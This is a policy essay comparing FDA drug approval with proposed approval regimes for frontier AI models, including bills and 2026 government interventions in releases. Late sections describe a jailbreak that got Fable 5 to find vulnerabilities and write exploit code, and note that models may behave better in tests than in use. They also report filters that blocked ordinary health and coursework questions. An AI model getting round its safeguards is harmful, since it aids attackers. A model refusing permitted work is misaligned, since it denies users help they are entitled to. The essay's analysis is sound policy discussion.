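Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. If scientists had run out of easy discoveries, new drugs should have become rarer everywhere. According to figures Peltzman cites, America introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one Britain introduced in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. Other economists later also used British industry as a control group. People came to call the American delay the "drug lag".

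The British comparison is good evidence that American rules reduced the supply of new drugs. It is weaker evidence that patients were worse off, because a count of drugs available abroad but not in America includes bad ones, and in 1961 it would have included thalidomide.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy text, cites the results of off-label prescribing in America as evidence that the FDA does more harm than good. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it off-label for others, even though those uses haven't passed the FDA's test of effectiveness. Off-label use therefore gives some idea of medicine without the 1962 effectiveness requirement. But every drug used this way has already passed a safety review and has a record in patients, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if companies could sell entirely new drugs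 without approval.

### What faster review gained

New drugs usually won approval within a few months in the 1950s, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008), but reviews grew longer after thalidomide. By 1991 the average review took 33 months. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It later promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for drugs expected to offer a significant improvement. By 2001 the average review had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

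Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated whether faster review was worth it by valuing the extra time that patients and companies had with each drug. They put the total gain at $18–31 billion, equivalent to 180,000–310,000 years of life, and the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 years of life. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawn drug to faster review and assumed that nobody benefited from those drugs. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), widened the estimated gain to $14–31 billion.

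The figures for years of life gained make the result look more secure than it is, because they are the total gain in dollars, including drug companies' profits, divided by $100,000 per year of life. Patients' share of the gain in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* was $5–19 billion, or 50,000–190,000 years of life at the same rate. The low end of that range is slightly below the upper bound on losses. Faster review still looks worthwhile on these figures, especially since the bound on losses is meant to be too high, but by a smaller margin.

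### One drug that could reverse the result

Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, went on sale in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues estimated that it had caused 1,349 deaths. They used reports that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA when they suspect a side effect. Most side effects are never reported, as many as 94% for some kinds of drug, and the FDA warns against using these reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs.

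David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and several colleagues used medical records instead. They compared members of a large Californian health plan who took Vioxx with members who took similar painkillers, and applied the difference to prescriptions across the country. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000–140,000 heart attacks. If 44% were fatal, as Graham's team assumed, Vioxx killed about 39,000–62,000 people. At 16.2 years lost per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, that is 630,000 to 1 million years of life. Even the lower number is twice the Philipson team's highest estimate of the years gained from faster review. In dollars, replacing the Philipson team's Vioxx figures with Graham's turns a gain of $14–31 billion into a loss of $1–201 billion.

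Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, objected that these were "not real deaths" but the output of a model with many assumptions. Those assumptions could well be far off, though the reports the FDA received were almost certainly a severe undercount. It is harder to tell whether faster review was responsible. Nobody has shown that the FDA would have rejected Vioxx if it had taken another year to read the application, so blaming the fee law for every death is too harsh.

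More of the blame may belong to what happened after approval. Graham's estimate, spread evenly over five years, implies roughly 8,000–12,000 deaths for each year Vioxx was on sale, so noticing the problem a year earlier would have saved many lives. The FDA's organisation made this difficult. Officials who monitored drugs on the market traditionally acted as consultants to the divisions that had approved the drugs. They needed those divisions to agree before they could change a warning label or propose a withdrawal, which meant asking colleagues to accept that they might have made a mistake.

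### Approvals just before a deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter admitted to missing several warnings and published corrected numbers, but pointed out that the FDA's own records had errors too. The corrected numbers still showed the pattern, though it was somewhat weaker. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of the other 226. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 would have had such problems instead of 13.

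A larger study followed 337 drugs (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). Approvals clustered in the last months before a deadline, and the cluster shifted when Congress moved the deadline. Drugs approved in the final two months had 3.27 times the odds of a serious new warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure depends on only a few drugs.

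Difficult drugs might take longer, and so reach the deadline more often. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing similar drugs, but they couldn't rule it out. However, the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have been even more difficult, and this counts against the explanation.

If the deadline did cause the problems, the reason might be that reviewers had to rush a drug's label, including its warnings, which they usually settle at the end of the review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing to finish labels and having too little time to consult outside experts. Carpenter and colleagues also found that outside committees were less likely to review a drug once the FDA had deadlines. By making delay visible, the deadlines gave officials more reason to avoid it than to avoid a poor label. A reviewer who missed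 a deadline would be in trouble immediately, while the harm from a poor label might take years to appear, if anyone noticed it at all.

This evidence is consistent with faster review doing more good than harm overall. Cutting the average review from 33 months to 19 could help many patients even if the last few weeks of some reviews were dangerously rushed. The FDA might have kept most of the benefit while giving reviewers a short extension to finish a label.

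### How much proof a deadly disease requires

The FDA normally asks for the same strength of statistical evidence whatever the disease. A drug that doesn't work can look good in a trial by luck, so the usual standard allows at most a 2.5% chance of approving it. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what the limit would be if regulators chose it to minimise harm to patients.

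They considered a drug that either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and assumed that each was equally likely before the trial. In their model the expected harm is

½ × (αNc₁ + nc₁) + ½ × (βNc₂ + nγNc₂)

The first half covers a drug that doesn't work. N is the number of people with the disease, α is the chance of approving the drug by mistake, and c₁ is the harm its side effects do to each person who takes it, including the n people who take it in the trial. The second half covers a drug that works. Here β is the chance of rejecting it by mistake, and c₂ is the harm the untreated disease does to each person. The last term is the cost of delay, because each additional pair of participants, one on the drug and one in the comparison group, lengthens the trial while everyone with the disease waits. The model sets the cost of the delay from each pair, γ, at 0.00004 of the harm of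 rejecting the drug altogether.

The two measures of harm came from US data on death and disability, and were scored on a scale where 1 is death. Side effects scored 0.07 whatever the disease. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer only 0.05, because most men with prostate cancer live with it for a long time. A computer can then find the trial size and standard of proof that minimize total harm.

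| Disease | Severity | Best limit on mistaken approvals | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) put the optimal false-positive threshold for drug trials at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

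The reasoning is the same as for the man deciding whether to have a biopsy. Once the trial is over, approving the drug is better if the chance that it works, times c₂, exceeds the chance that it doesn't, times c₁. The chance that it works must exceed about 9% for a pancreatic cancer drug and about 58% for a prostate cancer drug. The threshold is lower for pancreatic cancer because a dying patient with no other treatment loses little by trying a drug that fails.

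The model's exact numbers are less reliable than the direction of its results. It assumes that half of all drugs in these trials work. If only 27% did, which is close to the FDA's figure for the share of drugs that get past phase 3, the best limit for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would fall from 28% to about 17%, still seven times the usual limit. The model also assumes that every drug has the same average side effects, so it doesn't account for an unusually harmful drug like Vioxx. Finally, it assumes that companies would keep testing the same drugs, but they might bring forward weaker ones if the standard of proof were lower.

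In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials, which combine a trial's data with what researchers already knew. It had published such guidance for medical devices in 2010 but had held back for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). Using earlier evidence can make trials smaller, but it doesn't by itself make the standard of proof depend on how deadly the disease is, and the FDA hasn't moved towards that. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach the guidance proposes is to set the trial up to keep the usual rate of mistaken approvals.

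### Early access for patients who cannot wait

The FDA already has four programmes for serious diseases that offer faster review, more help from the agency or easier measures of success. Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the FDA's descriptions of these programmes to suggest that any of them allows a higher chance of statistical error.

Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, lets a company show that a drug has an effect likely to predict a benefit, such as shrinking a tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the drug fails.

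Accelerated approval worked well for HIV, because the amount of virus in the blood turned out to predict patients' survival. Its record in cancer is worse. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. By 2023, later trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 29, and companies had withdrawn ten. The drugs may have helped some people in the 26 uses without a proven benefit, but patients and insurers paid for years of treatment without knowing whether it helped.

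Expanded access, sometimes called compassionate use, lets a patient with a serious illness and no good alternative take an unapproved drug outside a trial, if the doctor, the company and the FDA agree. It does not change the standard for approval. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 requests from 2012 to 2015. The FDA is rarely the obstacle, but a company can still refuse, for example because it has too little of the drug or fears that a death will complicate its application for approval. Because expanded access reaches few people, it adds little risk overall but also does little to reduce the drug lag.

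### Where speed was cheap

Some changes sped up approval with almost no loss of safety because they shortened the wait without reducing the testing. The clearest case is hiring more reviewers so that applications spend less time in a queue, which was much of the reason for charging fees. Approving generic drugs sooner also carries little of the risk of approving something new, because generics copy medicines that patients have already used for years. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after Congress renewed the fees for generic drugs in 2017 and eased the barriers to making them, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper copies reduced the reward for inventing new drugs, but the paper estimates that patients gained more than they lost.

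The same paper finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the quick approval of vaccines in 2020. Companies still tested the first COVID-19 vaccines on tens of thousands of people. They saved time by overlapping steps they would normally take one after another, and by starting to manufacture doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked. That was expensive, and most of the money would have been wasted if the vaccines had failed, but the risk was mainly financial.

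Faster approval did more harm when regulators rushed final decisions or accepted weaker evidence without making sure that better evidence followed. Accelerated approval can still be worthwhile for a fatal disease with no treatment, where the Bayesian analysis suggests taking much larger risks. It is less worthwhile when the confirming trial comes late and the drug stays on sale whatever the result.

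## Whether AI models could be approved as drugs are

In 2017 "An FDA for Algorithms", by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, argued that complex drugs resemble algorithms that nobody can see inside. Tutt expected dangerous algorithms to cause crises like those that had built up the FDA's powers, and hoped governments could learn from that history instead of repeating it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, recalls listing checks like the FDA's first among three suggestions to the Senate that year.

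By July 2024 approval of any kind looked like "a distant prospect", according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. The idea returned in spring 2026, when Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the government might allow advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The comparison was loose, because the order the White House was then drafting was voluntary and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

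### Amodei's proposal and two bills

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules on AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are necessary to a modern economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify that an aircraft design is safe before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the new aircraft is better than the old one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to prove both that its drug is safe and that it works, so Amodei's proposal leaves out the second requirement.

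Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

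The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It also lists ways to prevent favouritism. The agency could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious risk, and never on its own opinion of a model. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and it might have to ask a court for an order. Anthropic had reason to care about favouritism. Within weeks the administration had barred foreigners from the company's newest models, and Adam Thierer, an opponent of AI licensing, said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to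 AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

In the same essay, Amodei asks the FDA to approve drugs faster. Montazerhodjat and Lo's model of drug trials implies that a looser standard of proof does less harm if AI produces drug candidates that work more often. By the same reasoning, AI models should face a stricter standard if they become more dangerous, so his request is less inconsistent than it looks.

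Congress has two rival bills. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.

| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An independent evaluator | A private verifier with a government licence, for the very largest developers | The National Security Agency (NSA) |
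| What they examine | Models and risk reports, in four areas | Whether the developer's safety plans are adequate | Help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| When | Regularly | At least every six months | Before release, within 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
| What can stop a model | An agency, perhaps through a court | Emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations |

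Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to step in before a catastrophe is imminent. Without that power, the bill is closer to compulsory auditing than to approval regulation.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to the FDA's system of drug approval as it worked under the 1938 law. A developer may release its model if the government misses the deadline, much as a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended its review. Drugs approved just before the FDA's later deadlines had more safety problems, possibly because reviewers rushed. NSA reviewers would face the same pressure as their deadline approached.

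### What drug approval depends on

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who studied those deadlines, has also examined the comparison with AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that the two parts of approval regulation, compulsory testing and a veto, strengthen each other. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company needs to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. AI developers replace their models much faster than drug companies replace drugs, so this incentive should work on them too.

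But drug approval also depends on conditions that AI mostly doesn't meet. Patients in the trials and all later patients take the same molecule, so the experiences of thousands of patients are evidence about the next one. Developers and their customers, however, can retrain an AI model or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either change can make it more dangerous. A regulator then has to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about another.

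The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a new report after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the weights or adding a feature that warrants reassessing catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the criteria. This rule handles changes by the developer reasonably well, but not changes by customers. It also does not address risks before release. A failed drug harms nobody if it is never sold, but thieves can steal and use a model that its developer never released. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before they train a model.

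Uncertainty about the harms is a bigger obstacle. Drug testers know to look for liver damage, and they know how to measure it and what it does to a patient. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can list what might happen but can't give the probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be more uncertain than this, because nobody can complete the list. They compare AI testing to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, when the regulators did not consider a large enough fall in house prices. Testers who play attackers can likewise miss whatever they don't think of, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.

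Two years later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan for federal rules because the plan's most important requirements, including risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that still do not exist. Amodei's short list of risks makes testing easier, since testers can study four dangers in depth, but it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

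Unlike most drugs, AI can also harm people who never use it, including people in other countries, for example by helping someone start an epidemic. The FDA could protect Americans from thalidomide while Europeans were buying it, but an American AI regulator that blocked a model would achieve much less if a foreign laboratory then released one with the same abilities. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries need common minimum rules for AI far more than they do for drugs. They find some encouragement in the history of medicine, because European drug rules used to be weaker than American ones but moved towards them rather than dragging American standards down.

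Finally, the FDA regulates a manageable number of companies, and others help keep drugs in check. Doctors decide who gets a drug, insurers refuse to pay for doubtful ones, and injured patients sue. AI has few such checks, and the company that deploys a model often isn't the one that made it, so it may not know enough about the model to test it. Training costs currently keep the number of frontier developers small, but cheaper methods could allow many more laboratories to develop frontier models. Large training runs are easier to regulate because they use so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice and report them.

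Supervision takes many people, even in well-organised industries. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. The FDA also has a large staff, but five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to do.

Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this proves approval impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Regulators gained the power to block drugs before sale only in 1938, after the science of testing had improved. AI regulators could start the same way, with registration and incident reports, and use what they learn to design tests. American states have roughly followed this path. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest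 ones that mirror what companies already do had become law.

Learning gradually may allow too much harm along the way. The poisoned medicine of 1937 killed about 100 people, which prompted Congress to act. Carpenter and Ezell accept that for the most catastrophic AI risks, society might not recover well enough to use the lesson, which is an argument for stricter rules from the start.

### Making companies produce evidence

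The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, but it thinks people have been copying the wrong part of the FDA. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised its study, argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, the FDA's main achievement was to make companies produce evidence, much of which then became available to doctors and researchers. Fines would not have the same effect on AI companies, which can budget for a fine more easily than for being unable to sell their product.

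The FDA also demands evidence of benefit. AI policy has mostly been about harm, and the usual AI safety test, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, can't show whether the model is useful. A regulator that measures only danger will see the harm that restricting access prevents but miss the benefits it blocks. It will overlook the virologist who is denied access, just as patients who die waiting for a drug are overlooked.

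Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But it is hard to see how a verifier would measure those benefits. A cancer trial can measure whether patients live longer, while the AI Now Institute notes that the maker of a general-purpose model rarely makes a claim specific enough to test.

The institute therefore thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications, such as a program that reads medical scans, and that financial regulation may be a better guide for the general models they are built on. This approach would work for many everyday harms but would do little to prevent the misuse that access restrictions are meant to stop, because someone who wants a dangerous virus will ask the general model directly.

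### Testing the comparison

The most obvious difference between a drug and a general model is that the drug has a stated use. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease and can weigh its side effects against that disease. Nobody could do this for every use of a general model. But a regulator can still test whether the model gives dangerous new help in a few named areas, and allow everything else. Amodei proposes this.

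A drug also has a dose. The first human trials look for an amount that patients can tolerate, and doctors can then prescribe less to someone frail. A model has no safe amount of use, because one answer to the wrong person could do more damage than a billion answers to everyone else. Approval can still work if regulators set the degree of access instead of a dose, so that the public gets a filtered version and vetted users get fuller access.

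Malicious users are a much more serious problem. Drug trials work because the patients in them resemble the patients who will take the drug later, so the rate of harm in the trial predicts the rate in the population. Suppose one AI user in 500,000 is malicious. A trial with 3,000 randomly chosen users would have less than a 1% chance of including one. The model would appear safe in almost every trial, however much it could help an attacker.

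Testers have to play the attacker instead. If they get dangerous help from the model, they have shown that it is possible, but if they fail, they have shown only that they couldn't do it in the time they had. Someone may find a new trick a month after approval, whereas a drug's side effects don't result from people searching for ways to cause them. The comparison therefore fails in the form Hassett gave it. No test can prove a model safe the way a large trial can bound the rate of a side effect, so approval would have to be provisional, with continued monitoring and the power to revoke it.

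Aviation has also faced adversaries, and it relies on more than aircraft certification to protect against them. After the attacks of September 2001, the FAA changed its design rules to require stronger cockpit doors, but airports also screen passengers. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model's safeguards before release and check some of its users afterwards.

Aviation is also a useful guide to products that change. A manufacturer that makes a major change to an approved aircraft has to get the change approved. This process went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing presented it as a new version of an old aircraft, and its own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. New flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would face both problems, since developers constantly release variants of earlier models and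 have most of the expertise. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Models that change after release could still be approved, but the regulator would need its own experts and a strict rule about what counts as a new model.

The comparison with drug approval fails in one respect when a model's weights are released. The FDA can approve a drug on limited evidence and withdraw approval later, which works as long as pharmacies stop selling the drug. A regulator couldn't withdraw an open-weight model this way because people would keep their copies, so it would have to treat the decision to allow release as final.

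### Did regulation make drugs and aircraft safe?

An anonymous biologist criticized Amodei's examples in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux. The biologist points out that India and Turkey control medicines more loosely than America does, yet misuse of medicines is not a major cause of death there. America deregulated its airlines in 1978, and fares fell while flying stayed very safe. If strict control isn't what keeps people alive in these cases, the examples are poor evidence for strict control of AI.

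Both examples are weaker than they look. Companies can sell drugs in India and Turkey that they have already tested to satisfy American and European regulators, so both countries get much of the benefit of approval without imposing all of its requirements themselves. Loose control of manufacturing has also killed people. In 2022 about 70 children died in the Gambia after taking cough syrups made in India. The World Health Organization found diethylene glycol in the syrups, the same poison that killed Americans in 1937. The 1978 airline law deregulated fares and routes, but the FAA continued to certify aircraft. This suggests that a government can remove much of its regulation and keep the part that prevents crashes.

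The biologist's objection about survivorship bias is better. Drug and aircraft regulation come to mind because they lasted, while few people remember the controls that governments imposed and later dropped. The United States, for example, once classified cryptography, which now protects online payments, as a munition. Judging regulation only by the rules that survived would overrate it, just as judging fund managers only by the funds still open would overrate them. Amodei's essay doesn't answer this objection. A fair comparison would include the abandoned controls and estimate the harm they did while in force.

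The biologist also says that whoever wants to restrict a technology should have to prove that it is unusually dangerous, since nearly every technology can do harm. Drug law puts the burden of proof on the seller. Neither rule seems right in every case, because waiting for proof of danger does far more harm when a mistake could start an epidemic than when its effects would be small. Requiring tests without giving regulators a veto would be a reasonable start, since it would produce the evidence that the biologist says is missing.

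Regulation could also keep a bad safeguard in place. When Fable 5 launched, its filters blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic loosened them within about two months, but under a law that requires a review after every substantial modification, it might have had to wait another 30 or 60 days while patients went on getting worse answers. The biologist imagines a rule that makes every new model copy the launch filters, though no proposal goes that far.

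### Delaying every field at once

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* centrally argues that delaying a heart drug hurts people with heart disease, but when a regulator delays a general model, everyone who would have used it loses something, whether they read scans, translate medical records, detect fraud or repair software. The paper adds that models often last 10 to 15 months, so a 60-day review would take up 13–20% of that time. Officials would also have the same reason as drug reviewers to be slow.

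The argument is right about breadth, but two things make the loss smaller. Users waiting for a new model still have the old one, so they lose only the difference between the two, while a patient waiting for a drug may have no treatment. And if a regulator delays every model by two months, users are always two months behind, but that delay grows only if reviews also slow work on the next model. This might happen if developers need money or data from one release to build another, or if they use their best models to do the research.

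If a new model were worth $20 billion a year more to its users than the old one, a 60-day wait for review would cost them about $3.3 billion. Righetti estimated the harm from AI-assisted epidemics at about $100 billion a year before safeguards, so the review would pay for itself if it removed just over 3% of that harm for one year. But experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected other protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The review would then have to remove about a third of the rest to break even. It could still be worthwhile, especially if it also prevented cyberattacks, but the case for it would be less clear.

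*Out of Control* also warns that small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford to wait for approval. The proposals address this with thresholds. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A shortage of verifiers could still hold back a growing company that crosses those thresholds. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. The constitutional objection also remains unresolved. Because AI systems produce text, an American court might treat compulsory approval as an unlawful restraint on speech before publication.

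The delay argument is strongest against a regulator that has to hold back the whole model until it has finished testing. When Anthropic was unsure about biology, it restricted biology and let programmers and lawyers use Fable 5 straight away. A regulator could also approve a model for general use and hold back one area until testers had examined it. The American AI Security Act leaves some room for this, since the NSA could recommend as little as a filter on one subject. But every user would still have to wait while the agency decided what to recommend.

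## Who decides who gets access

US government researchers had already tested some AI models before release, by agreement with the developers. In June 2026, before either bill had reached Congress, the government began to intervene in the releases. Within a month it had barred foreigners from one company's newest models and asked another company to hold back its own. Opponents of approval regulation saw this as what they had warned about. Many supporters were unhappy too, because the government was negotiating privately with companies instead of setting the public rules they had asked for.

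### A voluntary order

The administration was divided from the start. Other officials had to walk back Hassett's comparison of AI reviews to the FDA's, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with the danger that new models can find software flaws for attackers to exploit. The White House had considered a 90-day review but settled on a maximum of 30 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

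Under the order, federal agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can protect critical infrastructure.

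Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer.

Taking part is voluntary, but according to Mondaq's analysis it was likely to be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that declined would risk damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. Officials had 60 days to work out the details and intervened twice before the deadline.

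### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a directive under its export control powers. It normally uses these powers to restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The directive suspended access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

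Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

The directive cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

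Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could also write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, since an attacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same thing with Kimi.

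Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 100 executives, security experts and academics from outside the company also asked the government to lift the directive. In a letter organised by Alex Stamos, they argued that the jailbreak only let Fable review code for flaws, which defenders do every day. According to SC Media, they also called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic disagrees, and says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. That disagreement doesn't affect the case against the ban, because the jailbreak didn't unlock the abilities that Anthropic considers unique to Mythos.

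The government had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic had been warning since April about what its Mythos models could do to computer networks, and someone had got past Fable's safeguards within days of its launch. Turning a model off before investigating can be sensible when the harm might be irreversible. But testing whether an older model could do the same things should have taken days at most, and the controls lasted until 30 June. If the new models were worth $20 billion a year more to their users than the old ones, as in the earlier example of a 60-day review, 19 days offline cost users about $1 billion.

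The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. Fable now has a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier therefore made Fable slightly worse for programmers in order to block something that much weaker models could already do.

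### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it started with about 20 customers instead. The administration was worried about cyberattacks, though OpenAI judged Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete one on its own. OpenAI added that such tests can't cover every way people might combine a model with other tools, and gave this as one of its own reasons for a phased release.

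Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Sam Altman said that reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them, in a process involving the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. The reviewers paid attention to Sol's ability in biology, among other things, although the tests in the June order cover only cyber capabilities. The administration agreed to a broad release on 8 July, and OpenAI began it the next day.

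The public waited 13 days, about 3–4% of the 10 to 15 months that a model often lasts. That is a small loss if it happens once. The companies worried more about the next model, because neither knew what it would have to show, or to whom.

### The partner list

In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had also taken over deciding which companies could use the most restricted cyber models, through a programme called Gold Eagle (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak.

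The White House denied that it approves releases. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," an official said (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's description of the Sol preview leaves the government's role less clear. The company said it chose trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean anything from informing the government as a courtesy to letting it veto partners.

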